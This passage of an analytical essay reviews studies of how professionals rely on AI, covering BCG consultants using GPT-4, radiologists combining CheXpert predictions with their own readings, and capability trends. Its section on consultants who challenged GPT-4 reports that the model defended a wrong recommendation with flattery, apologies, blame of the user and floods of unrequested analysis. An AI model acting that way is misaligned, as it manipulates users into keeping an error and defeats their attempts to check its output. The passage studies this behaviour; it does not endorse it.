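The consultants' chat logs provide more direct evidence. Steven Randazzo, a doctoral student at Warwick Business School, and several members of the BCG team analysed how 244 consultants had used GPT-4. These are almost certainly the assisted consultants from the Kleding case, since the number matches and *3 ways to use AI*, Walsh's article for MIT Sloan, describes the same task. The analysis therefore adds detail about the same experiment but does not test its result a second time.

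The researchers sorted the consultants by who decided what needed doing and who decided how to do it.

- Cyborgs, about 60% of the group, chose the steps themselves but worked through each one in conversation with GPT-4. They broke the task into parts, gave the model a role to play, added data and objected to its answers.
- Centaurs, 14%, kept control of both decisions and used GPT-4 for narrow requests. One asked how to calculate a market's growth rate between 2013 and 2017, then did the sum in Excel.
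- Self-automators, 27%, handed over both. They typically pasted all the material into one or two prompts and took what came back.

The self-automators are the best evidence that some consultants stopped checking. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, 44% of them, or about 12% of all the assisted consultants, submitted GPT-4's text unchanged, and the rest made only superficial edits. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, stress that these were skilled, motivated people who knew the firm was evaluating their performance. Lifshitz suspects that the share is higher in ordinary offices, where nobody is studying how people work. The share could also be lower there, because BCG had encouraged the consultants to use the tool.

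Centaurs chose the right brand most often. None of the three summaries of the research gives the rate for each group, but the overall results limit what those rates could be. There were about 34 centaurs, and 159 of the 244 consultants were right. The cyborgs and self-automators together were therefore right between about 60% of the time, if every centaur was right, and about 65%, if the centaurs did barely better than average. That is 20 to 25 points worse than the control group.

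The self-automators alone could account for the loss. If the other assisted consultants had erred as often as the control group, about 57 of the 66 self-automators would have had to be wrong to produce the 85 wrong answers. This is possible if GPT-4 nearly always failed the case when someone pasted it in whole. The self-automators were also 27% of the assisted consultants, close to the earlier estimate that about 23% of consultants adopted the model's answer. But Candelon and colleagues report that centaurs also beat cyborgs, and that some cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its own work and then accepted its defence of a wrong answer. At least part of the loss therefore seems to have come from people who were working hard at the task. The cyborgs' accuracy would show how much of the loss came from them.

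The comparison does not prove that working like a centaur makes people more accurate, because the consultants chose how they worked. Someone who spotted the catch in the interviews before opening the chat would have needed GPT-4 only for small jobs, and would look like a centaur in the logs. Stronger analysts may also have been more inclined to keep control of the work. In follow-up interviews, centaurs suggested that they had partly wanted to avoid relying too much on the AI, so some of them were already cautious when they chose how to work.

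The prompting course may also have encouraged consultants to hand over the task. Candelon and colleagues write that the consultants did not receive different instructions on how to work with AI, but about half had taken the course. The summaries do not show how many self-automators were in that half. If most were, the training may partly explain the 27%.

The researchers also argue that centaurs deepened their knowledge of the business problem, cyborgs learned to work with AI, and self-automators did neither. One case that took at most an hour can show what people practised, but it is weak evidence about lasting expertise.

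### What happened when consultants challenged GPT-4

In a separate paper, Randazzo and colleagues studied the consultants who did question the model. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that 72 consultants tried to validate GPT-4's output. The researchers searched the conversation logs for prompts in which a consultant asked the model to clarify or justify a suggestion, or pointed out an inconsistency, and sorted the model's replies by the kind of persuasion they contained. The logs held 4,339 prompts, probably from all 244 consultants, since 72 people could hardly have typed 60 prompts each in about half an hour.

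After a first challenge, GPT-4 usually restated its recommendation with more statistics and other supporting detail. If the consultant persisted, it offered apologies, praise and assurances of effort but did not change the recommendation. Further challenges brought a wider mix of appeals, which the researchers classify under the classical rhetorical headings of credibility, logic and emotion. A reply might describe an error as minor, blame the user for not supplying financial data, or agree with the user and carry on as before. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model sometimes produced large amounts of unrequested analysis, which could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own judgement.

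This finding complicates the claim that workers stop checking, because these 72 people did check. If they went wrong, it was by asking the AI whether its own answer was wrong. Telling staff to check more carefully might help a self-automator, but could do little for a consultant who checks by asking more questions in the same chat. The researchers therefore recommend checking facts outside the conversation and using a separate AI system to criticise the first one's output.

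The crucial number is how often a consultant had the right brand in mind and gave it up after GPT-4's reply. Neither Walsh's article nor Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026), a *Harvard Business Review* piece on the same research, gives this number in its summary of the findings. A tally of persuasive replies shows what GPT-4 wrote when challenged, but not whether the replies changed anyone's mind. Some consultants probably kept their answer, and others may have had no view to abandon. Measuring the effect would require an experiment comparing consultants who received these replies with others whose model answered challenges neutrally.

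Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, objects on his website that the study tested the 2023 version of GPT-4, so its findings may not apply to current models. He also doubts that the case has a correct answer, and if it doesn't, defending the first recommendation would not be a fault. Finally, he argues that language models imitate people, who usually defend an answer when asked to validate it.

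The point about age is right, and it applies to every result from these chat logs. The point about the correct answer is weaker. In the journal article, Dell'Acqua and his co-authors maintain that the case has an objectively correct recommendation, and about 84% of the control group reached it independently, which would be unlikely if the three brands were equally defensible. But BCG decided which brand was correct and has not named it, so outsiders cannot judge the case. Downes's account of why the model defends itself is consistent with the findings. If the model reliably justifies its answer when asked, whether or not the answer is right, then the justification is weak evidence for the answer, and a user who takes it as confirmation is mistaken. His objection applies more to the researchers' language. Lifshitz attributes the replies to a design that aims at "adoption and stickiness," but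 researchers cannot tell from chat logs why a model writes as it does.

### What time and chat logs show about effort

Assisted consultants may have spent less time on the case because GPT-4 could draft the note, though the shorter time is often read as a sign that they stopped thinking. Typing a note of 500 to 750 words at 40 words a minute takes roughly 12 to 19 minutes, and the two assisted groups finished about 7 and 12 minutes sooner than the control group. Drafting alone could account for all the time saved, even if the assisted consultants spent as long on the analysis as the control group. Consultants in the product-launch arm also worked faster with GPT-4, and their answers were better.

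A consultant may also have stopped early because she believed she had the answer. The spreadsheet was misleading too, so she could have read GPT-4's analysis closely, checked it against the spreadsheet and found that they agreed. She would then have been wrong without withdrawing effort, and GPT-4's confident analysis would have encouraged the error. Consultants in the control group also stopped when they thought they were finished, and 20 of them were wrong.

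The chat logs cannot show whether consultants checked GPT-4's answers, because they record what consultants typed, not what they read or thought. A consultant who pasted in the case and then spent ten minutes with the interviews would leave the same record as one who pasted it in and took a break. Of the 244 consultants, 172 never tried to validate GPT-4's output in the chat. At least 87 of those 172 still chose the right brand, a minimum that assumes all 72 who challenged the output were right. Many of those 87 must have checked the answer against the interviews or not taken it from GPT-4.

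The two readings imply different effects of incentives. If consultants were saving effort, a larger reward for choosing the right brand should have led more of them to go back to the interviews, and Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives may keep workers attentive. If they sincerely believed a convincing analysis, a larger reward would have changed little, because they would have seen no reason to look again. The loss appeared even though BCG rewarded performance, which counts somewhat against the idea that effort was the whole problem. But everyone faced the same incentives, so the experiment cannot show how many more consultants would have caught the error with a larger reward.

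## The view that experts check but combine AI advice with their own judgement wrongly

Unlike the BCG team, Agarwal and colleagues varied the reward for good work when they tested radiologists with and without AI predictions. They offered some radiologists, chosen at random, a chance to win a $120 gift card for accurate readings. The bonus had no measurable effect on accuracy, with or without the AI's predictions.

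The radiologists spent about 4% longer on each patient when they had the AI's predictions, and their answers moved towards those predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of them, yet seeing its output did not raise their average accuracy, and on some kinds of case it made them less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to how the radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own. On this view, an expert can study an X-ray carefully, take the AI's prediction seriously and still give a worse answer than she would have given alone.

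### How the radiology experiment worked

The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They always saw the X-ray, and the researchers randomly added the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. This information can help when an image is ambiguous. For example, a cloudy area in the lung may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes an infection more likely.

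The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each condition it looks for. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an unusual appearance of the heart or the space around it). For each finding, the radiologist used a slider to state how likely it was and, unless she had ruled it out, decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

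Because radiologists differ a lot in skill, each of them worked under several conditions, in one of three arrangements:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists at VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare group, read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then read the same patients again with it.

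The two-week gaps, known as a washout, gave the VinMec radiologists time to forget the AI's earlier predictions. The gaps seem to have worked, since the radiologists' answers moved towards a prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. Reading each patient first without AI and then with it reduces the memory problem, but it cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of a second look.

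To make sure the radiologists understood the tool, the researchers also had each of them look at 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions, read how well it had performed in earlier research and answer comprehension questions correctly before starting.

Deciding who was right was harder, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. Only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can confirm an enlarged heart, for instance. The researchers asked a panel of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, to read all 324 cases with the clinical history. They counted a patient as having a condition if the specialists' probabilities for it averaged more than 50%.

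### Why an accurate AI did not raise average accuracy

The researchers scored the AI and each radiologist by the chance that they would rate a randomly chosen patient with a condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 50%. The AI scored 85%, higher than 78% of the radiologists did. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own reading would have raised the score to 88%.

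The AI outperformed 89% of the radiologists at spotting atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) but only 42% at spotting oedema (fluid in the lungs).

The researchers measured a radiologist's error as the gap between the probability she stated and the panel's verdict, which was either 0 or 100%. With the X-ray alone, the average gap was 22.6 percentage points. Adding the AI's predictions increased it by 0.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points, or 4%. The radiologists did take the AI's predictions into account, as seeing them moved their answers about 18% closer to the AI's.

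On average, the gains and losses from seeing the AI's predictions cancelled out. When the AI put the probability of a condition close to zero, radiologists who saw the prediction became more accurate. When the prediction was uncertain, roughly between 20% and 60%, they became less accurate and made more wrong decisions about follow-up. Correct use of the AI would not produce such losses, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists either reasoned incorrectly or had mistaken beliefs about the AI.

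The researchers also sorted cases by the radiologists' answers without AI, and found that the AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that the condition was absent. This evidence is weaker because someone who gives an extreme answer on one reading will tend to give a less extreme one on the next, with or without AI. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem because the prediction for a given X-ray does not change.

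### The model of how radiologists combine evidence

Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' reasoning with a model that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. The model uses odds instead of percentages. A 25% chance equals odds of 1 to 3, because the condition is absent three times for each time it is present.

The strength of the AI's evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the AI is to give a certain prediction to a patient who has the condition than to one who does not. The rules of probability require the radiologist to multiply her own odds by this ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the model then gives each part a weight:

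log(odds with AI) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(odds without AI)

The left-hand side is the radiologist's final belief. The weight *b* measures how strongly she responds to the AI. At *b* = 1 she gives its evidence the correct weight, at *b* = 0 she ignores it, and above 1 she gives it too much weight. The weight *d* measures how strongly she responds to her own reading. Someone who combines the evidence perfectly has *b* = *d* = 1.

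Perfect reasoning also requires the right likelihood ratio. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so she already knows some of the information in the AI's prediction. The correct ratio counts only what the prediction adds to her own reading.

The model allows for three errors. Radiologists show automation bias when they give the AI's evidence too much weight relative to their own (*b* greater than *d*), and automation neglect when they give it too little (*b* less than *d*). They show signal dependence neglect when they treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, though it rests partly on what they have already seen.

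#### Which errors can make help harmful

Automation neglect, which means giving the AI's advice too little weight, cannot make that advice harmful if the radiologist gives her own reading its proper weight. Her belief moves in the right direction, but not far enough. If it still moves enough to change her decision, giving the advice its proper weight would have changed the decision too, so the change is an improvement. She misses some of the benefit but does no worse than she would have done alone.

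Automation bias can do harm by moving a professional's belief too far in the direction of the AI's advice. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of disease at 1 to 3, the AI's new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, and she recommends treatment whenever the chance of disease is above 50%. The correct combined odds are 2 to 3, a 40% chance, so she should not recommend treatment. If she counts the AI's evidence at double strength (*b* = 2), she reaches odds of 4 to 3, a 57% chance, and recommends treatment that she would rightly have withheld without the AI.

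Signal dependence neglect can do harm whatever the weights are. It can make evidence look stronger than it is, or even reverse its apparent direction. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 50% because of a suspicious shadow, and the AI then gives the patient a moderately high score. Most patients score lower, so the score looks like evidence for the condition. But if patients with a shadow like this one usually score higher still, the moderate score is evidence against the condition, and she should lower her estimate. If she ignores the overlap between the shadow and the score, she will raise it.

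A radiologist who gives her own reading the wrong weight (*d* other than 1) can also do worse with the AI's help. Agarwal and colleagues do not attribute the harm to this because they estimate that *d* is close to 1. They also estimate that *b* is well below *d*, which rules out automation bias for the typical radiologist, so they attribute the harm to signal dependence neglect.

### A worked example of double-counting

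Suppose a radiologist sees a faint cloudy patch and puts the chance of airspace opacity at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. The AI bases its prediction entirely on the same patch. About 15% of all patients have the condition, compared with about 41% of patients with this AI score, so the score multiplies the odds for a typical patient by about 4.

The radiologist has already taken the patch into account, so the prediction gives her no new information and her estimate should stay at 25%. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by 4 and gets 4 to 3, or a 57% chance. That is higher than both her own estimate and the 41% that the AI's score implies, because she has counted the patch twice.

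If she also gives the AI only half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by 2, the square root of 4. Her odds become 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. Underweighting the AI partly offsets the double-counting, but her estimate is still too high.

| How the radiologist treats the AI's prediction | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that it adds nothing new | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Independent evidence at full weight | 4 to 3 | 57% |
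| Independent evidence at half weight | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| Independent evidence at the weights estimated for the radiologists (*b* = 0.26, *d* = 0.88) | about 0.55 to 1 | 35% |

The remaining error can still change what happens to the patient. Agarwal and colleagues estimate from the radiologists' follow-up decisions that the typical radiologist considered a missed condition about twice as bad as a false alarm. Someone with those priorities should recommend follow-up when the chance of the condition is above about 33%. The radiologist in the example would not recommend it without AI, but she would once her estimate was 35%, although nothing she has learned justifies the change.

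Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, study this offsetting effect in general. In their model, a worker who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own can become less accurate as the AI becomes more capable, because a stronger AI gives her more evidence to count twice. For a worker who trusts the AI fully, this can happen once she holds more than half of the AI's evidence. For a worker who gives the AI about a quarter of its proper weight, it can happen only if she holds more than about 86% of it. Some distrust therefore protects a worker who double-counts, and the best level of trust depends on how good the AI is and how much its evidence overlaps with hers.

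### How well the model fits the radiologists' answers

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights using only the radiologists who read the same patient both with and without AI. In the best-fitting model, radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading and give its evidence about 30% of the weight they give their own (*b* = 0.26, *d* = 0.88). Two rival models, in which radiologists allow for the overlap between the AI's prediction and their own reading, fit much worse, with misfit scores of 29 and 32 against 3 for the best model.

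The strongest evidence for double-counting comes from cases where the AI's prediction was uncertain. When it was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities than they did without it. Ideal use of the AI would have lowered their probabilities, and only underweighting it would also have lowered them, but by less.

The researchers also considered whether fear of being sued made radiologists unwilling to rule anything out, so that they reported the higher of their own probability and the AI's. Radiologists following that rule would never lower their estimates, but those in the study did when the AI's prediction was near zero, which is where the AI helped most.

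Another test compares how strong the AI's evidence looks by itself with how strong it is given the radiologist's own reading. The table shows the change in the radiologists' error, in percentage points, when they could see the AI's predictions. Negative numbers are improvements.

| The AI's evidence, taken by itself | Share of assessments | Observed change in error | Change with ideal use | Change in the best-fitting model |
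|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks no stronger than it is | 25% | −9.5 | −20.8 | −1.8 |
| Points the right way but looks too strong | 52% | +3.2 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Points the wrong way | 23% | +4.2 | −8.5 | +2.3 |

The model predicts the direction of the change in all three rows, which the model of ideal use does not. But when the rows are weighted by their share of assessments, the best-fitting model produces only about a fifth of both the observed harm and the observed gain. Some of the difference may be noise between a radiologist's two readings, since the researchers used the reading without AI to sort the cases. Double-counting is a good explanation of where the harm occurred, but the model leaves much of its size unexplained.

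#### Whether the radiologists really trusted the AI too little

The finding of automation neglect depends on taking the radiologists' percentages literally. People who say "90%" may be right only 70% of the time. When Agarwal and colleagues adjusted each radiologist's answers without AI to match how often the panel agreed with them, the estimates changed to *b* = 0.60 and *d* = 0.64. These estimates imply that the radiologists underweighted both sources by nearly the same amount, so automation neglect almost disappeared. The model with double-counting still fitted better than the other models, although all of them fitted worse than before.

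The adjusted weights matter for the offsetting effect because they would put the radiologist in the worked example at about 53% instead of 35%, close to the result for someone who gives the AI full weight. The evidence that radiologists ignored the overlap is therefore firmer than the evidence that they trusted the AI too little.

Mistaken beliefs about the AI may also have contributed to the radiologists' errors. In the largest group of radiologists, the AI's predictions for the two main findings averaged about 31%, whereas the panel found these conditions in about 15% of cases. A classifier can rank patients well and still give percentages that are too high. A radiologist who took a prediction of 40% at face value would have raised her estimate too far, even if she understood that the AI had looked at the same image. Agarwal and colleagues do not claim to know whether the radiologists reasoned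 badly or reasoned well from wrong beliefs.

The form of the model is also open to question. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 Americans judge from photographs whether people were over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. On average, participants moved their estimates seven percentage points towards the recommendation. They moved most when it contradicted a firm belief, whereas the log-odds model predicts relatively small changes there. Two other models of how people revise beliefs fitted the data better. The participants were not experts and saw a recommendation instead of a probability, so the result may not apply to radiologists. But if radiologists also overreact when the AI contradicts a firm belief, that could partly explain why the model predicts less harm than the researchers observed.

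### Giving each case to the radiologist or the AI alone

If radiologists with AI do no better on average than radiologists without it, a hospital might get better results by dividing the cases between radiologists and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best division for airspace opacity. At each level of the AI's prediction, they compared the errors of the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with AI. They added $10 per patient for a radiologist's time, treated the AI as free and chose the cheapest option under a range of assumptions about the cost of a missed condition.

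When a missed condition costs less than about $100, the AI should handle almost every case. As the cost rises, radiologists should take more cases, up to about 51%. In most of those cases, the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. This division would lead to fewer costly errors than having radiologists read every case, and it would save about $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

The AI and the radiologists were strong on different cases. When the AI's prediction was near zero, seeing it improved the radiologists' answers, but the AI alone was better still. When its prediction was uncertain, the radiologists did better than the AI, and seeing the prediction made their answers worse. So combining the two is rarely the best option.

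The researchers calculated this result directly from the accuracy they observed, so it does not depend on the log-odds model. But it does depend on how radiologists currently use the AI. If they combined the evidence perfectly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI once a missed condition cost more than $100.

Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the paper, has since argued for separating the roles. In a Radiological Society of North America press release about an editorial he wrote with the physician Eric Topol, he said that "we're stuck between distrust and dependence" (RSNA, 2025).

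A hospital would need to test such a division before adopting it. The calculation considers one condition at a time, but a single X-ray may show several, so a patient the AI clears of airspace opacity may still need a radiologist for something else. Radiologists might also behave differently if they knew the AI had handled the easy cases. The researchers acknowledge both problems and leave them to future work.

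### Limits of the radiology evidence

CheXpert is an academic classifier from 2019. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as similar to the commercial products that followed, but a newer system may make fewer uncertain predictions. CheXpert also gives a probability without an explanation, and the researchers say it is an open question whether their conclusions apply to generative AI.

Kong and colleagues analysed the answers of 643 people to multiple-choice questions, with help from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two language models from 2024. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. But people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight, much as the radiologists appeared to do, and GPT-4o alone would have beaten the people it helped. The researchers calculate that better-judged trust would have added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the weaker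 model. They could not measure well whether people double-counted information they shared with the AI, because there was little overlap.

The radiologists may have taken less care in the experiment than they would in a hospital, since no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Their accuracy suggests otherwise, because they disagreed with the panel on 19.4% of assessments of the two main findings, the same rate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally diagnosed these patients.

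Experience with a tool may also change how much weight radiologists give it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first, they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. This could mean that they had learned to weigh the AI's findings correctly, or that they had stopped questioning them. Patient deaths did not change, which is reassuring, but deaths are a blunt measure of diagnostic accuracy.

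The comparison between the AI and the radiologists depends on the panel's verdict, which may be wrong. When the researchers replaced the panel with the average reading of the other radiologists in the experiment, the AI outperformed only 43% to 48% of them instead of 78%. By this standard, seeing the AI's predictions raised the radiologists' average error by between 0.8 and 1.9 percentage points. Part of that rise comes from the standard itself, which was based on readings made without AI. A radiologist who followed the AI away from her colleagues therefore counted as wrong even if the AI was right. The basic pattern, in which uncertain predictions do harm, held under the alternative standards.

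Agarwal and colleagues preregistered the experiment but not how they estimated and compared the models. The paper may not have been peer reviewed. They first released it in July 2023 through the National Bureau of Economic Research, which does not submit its working papers to peer review, and have revised it several times since.

The radiology experiment's most important limit as evidence about tasks just outside AI's competence is that the harm occurred where the AI was uncertain, which is not the same as where it was wrong. A radiologist who sees a prediction of 40% can tell that the AI is unsure. On the Kleding case, GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong recommendation. The radiology experiment did not single out cases in which the AI was confident and mistaken, as trials with deliberately planted errors do, so its average result cannot show how radiologists would have responded to an answer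 like GPT-4's.

### How people can trust AI too little and still rely on it too much

The consulting study is usually read as showing that workers trust AI too much, whereas the best-fitting model of the radiologists' decisions implies that they trust it too little. These conclusions conflict if both describe how much weight people usually give to AI. A firm that believed the first would warn its staff against the AI, and a hospital that believed the second would encourage its radiologists to use it more.

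Both can be true because automation neglect concerns the weight a person gives the AI across many cases, while over-reliance concerns particular cases in which her own judgement would have been better. The radiologist who moves from 25% to 35% in the worked example does both. She gives the AI much less than its full weight, but its advice still leads her to choose a follow-up that she would rightly have declined. A person can also give too little weight to an AI when it is reliable and too much when it is not.

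The two jobs also gave people different reasons to rely on the AI. GPT-4 could write the whole note, so consultants who accepted its answer saved a good deal of work. CheXpert supplied only a probability, and radiologists still had to look at the image and move the slider themselves. Saving effort plausibly explains why 27% of consultants handed the whole task to GPT-4, but it doesn't explain the radiologists' behaviour well.

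Some consultants who did check may also have erred by double-counting, treating GPT-4's agreement with their own reading of the misleading spreadsheet as independent confirmation. The experiment cannot show how often this happened. If it was common, it might have helped to send consultants back to the interviews or have them choose a brand before opening the chat.

Advice to trust the AI more can worsen the estimates of people who double-count. In the worked example, raising the AI's weight from half to full moves the radiologist's estimate from 40% to 57%, when the correct answer is 25%. She would do better to consider what information the AI might have that she lacks. CheXpert used only the X-ray in front of her, so it sometimes had very little to add.

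## The view that the harm is narrow, dated or outweighed by the gains

The third view is that AI doesn't harm professional work often enough for the harm to be worth preventing, so it matters little whether workers stop checking or combine evidence badly. This view rests on three separate claims. The first is that the harm is narrow, because the best-known result comes from one task that the BCG team designed for GPT-4 to fail. The second is that it is dated, because models have improved greatly since April 2023. The last is that the gains outweigh it, because relying on an assistant that is usually right can make sense even if it sometimes misleads. Someone could accept only one of these claims, believing for instance that the newest models still fail some consulting cases but that consultants should use them anyway.

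### A task chosen to defeat GPT-4

Because the BCG team designed the Kleding case to make GPT-4 fail, the result shows that AI can harm skilled workers' performance but not how often it does.

The team's difficulty in finding a case that the model would fail suggests that few existed even in 2023, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. If people can't predict where a model will fail, they will struggle to write a case that it fails, even if there are many.

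AI makes a person's answer wrong only when its advice is misleading, the person follows it, and the person could have answered correctly without it. On the Kleding case, 84.5% of the control group were right, so most participants could have done the case without AI. On a task that people would have failed anyway, a wrong answer from the AI does little damage and a partly right one may help.

### BCG's second experiment

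*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a BCG experiment from March and April 2024 in which consultants used GPT-4 for data-science work outside their own skills. More than 60% of them had never written code or knew only the basics. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would be a useful guide but would get the answer wrong working alone. All three tasks were therefore outside GPT-4's frontier by the definition that fits the Kleding case.

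- In the coding task, consultants wrote Python code to clean and merge two sets of sales data and find the top five customers.
- In the statistics task, they looked for errors in an analysis plan of the sort ChatGPT might produce, interpreted charts and calculated probabilities.
- In the prediction task, they built a model from historical football results and estimated how predictable each match was.

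Each consultant received two of the three tasks at random and had 90 minutes for each. One group used ChatGPT after a short training session on prompting it for technical problems. The control group trained on Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. The table shows how many percentage points the consultants fell short of the benchmark set by the 44 BCG data scientists who did the same tasks without AI.

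| | Coding | Statistics | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group, points below data scientists | 63 | 32 | 43 |
| ChatGPT group, points below data scientists | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| Average gain from ChatGPT | 49 | 20 | 17 |
| Gain for consultants who had never coded | 55 | 31 | 9 (could be chance) |
| Gain for competent coders | 51 | 16 | 27 |
| Change in time taken | 9 minutes less | 2 minutes more (could be chance) | 14 minutes less |

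ChatGPT did not lower average performance on any of the tasks. The weakest result was an estimated gain of 9 points for consultants with no coding experience on the prediction task. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 26, so the experiment can't rule out modest harm to them.

BCG's own account of that task is less favourable. In *GenAI Doesn’t Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024) explain that ChatGPT was likely to misunderstand the goal if a consultant pasted in the whole task, so consultants with ChatGPT were "more likely to be led astray" than those without it. They give no figure for this, and it seems to conflict with the higher average score. Both could be true if ChatGPT badly misled some consultants but helped others enough to raise the average. ChatGPT users were also 15 points more likely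 to choose and correctly apply machine-learning methods, which suggests that many of them benefited.

#### How much the scoring matters

The coding result looks much less impressive if only a fully correct answer counts. Of the 167 consultants who submitted the coding task with ChatGPT, five got it completely right, compared with none of the 133 in the control group. Wiles and colleagues had planned to use this strict measure, but so few people succeeded that they switched to the share of correct steps. The 49-point gain therefore means that consultants with ChatGPT got much closer to the answer in the time allowed, but 97% of them would still have given a client the wrong list of five customers.

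GPT-4 might have appeared to do less harm on the Kleding case if the graders had given credit for each correct step as well as for the right brand, since a consultant can read a spreadsheet correctly and still name the wrong brand. Partial credit suits the coding task better, because a colleague can finish a nearly complete program, while a chief executive needs to know the right brand to invest in.

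Two other features of the experiment limit what it can show about over-reliance. The researchers told participants not to paste the statistics questions into ChatGPT, which discouraged them from handing over the whole task. Also, only 487 of the 986 consultants who signed up finished both tasks, though the two groups dropped out at similar rates and the gains remain after a standard adjustment for dropout. Most of the researchers worked for BCG, one worked for OpenAI, and BCG was paying Wiles as a consultant at the time.

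The second experiment supports the claim that the harm is narrow, because it shows that an AI's failure on a task isn't enough to make people worse at it. But the consultants were attempting someone else's job and had little skill for the AI to undermine, whereas those on the Kleding case were doing their own job. Employers most need a professional's judgement on tasks that she can do and the AI can't, and the second experiment didn't include any.

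### How far the frontier has moved since 2023

The simplest way to test whether the harm is dated would be to give the Kleding case to newer models. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* appeared in March 2026, but its main text reports results only for GPT-4.

The nearest substitute is *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, in which Karim Lakhani and his co-authors tested newer models on other business cases. They gave four successive OpenAI models the same 615 questions. Scores rose by about 23 percentage points in roughly two years, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, and the models improved on more than numerical questions. The models are also less likely to have been trained on these cases than on most test material, because publishers license the cases.

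GPT-5.4 scored 87.2% with partial credit but met every requirement on only 47.6% of the questions. Neither figure measures how likely it is to recommend the wrong brand. A note on Kleding could earn most of the marks for its analysis and still miss the detail in the interviews that decides the case. It could also name the right brand but fall short of full marks by omitting a minor point. Judging by these scores, a 2026 model would probably do better than GPT-4 on a case like Kleding, though by how much is uncertain.

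#### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses a broader measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites the earlier estimate that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January estimate of the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days.

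The control group took an average of 38 minutes on the Kleding case. That is about eleven times GPT-4's horizon but a small fraction of the horizon of the best models of 2026, so by this measure the case has moved from far beyond the frontier to well within it.

METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Margondai and colleagues note that the measure mostly covers software and research engineering, and that a horizon at 50% reliability gives little information about work that has to be right nearly every time.

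The second limit matters more for harm outside the frontier. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that METR's data fit a model in which an AI's chance of failing is the same for every minute of a task. Under that model, a system with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take people up to about 14 minutes. It would fail about 3% of tasks that take people 38 minutes, so a worker who had watched it succeed 30 times in a row would have little reason to expect a failure.

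Epoch AI, a research organisation, also finds rapid progress. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The index measures average ability, so it can rise a long way while models keep failing a particular type of task.

#### A smaller area outside the frontier

The boundary has probably moved further for some kinds of work than for others. Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote the AI developer Andrej Karpathy, who argues that capabilities "spike" around domains where answers are verifiable, because developers can train models by rewarding correct answers. Much of METR's evidence comes from software, where a test can often show whether the code works. No automatic test can show whether a company should invest in menswear or children's clothes. If Karpathy is right, METR's time horizons may overstate how far the frontier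 has moved for strategy cases.

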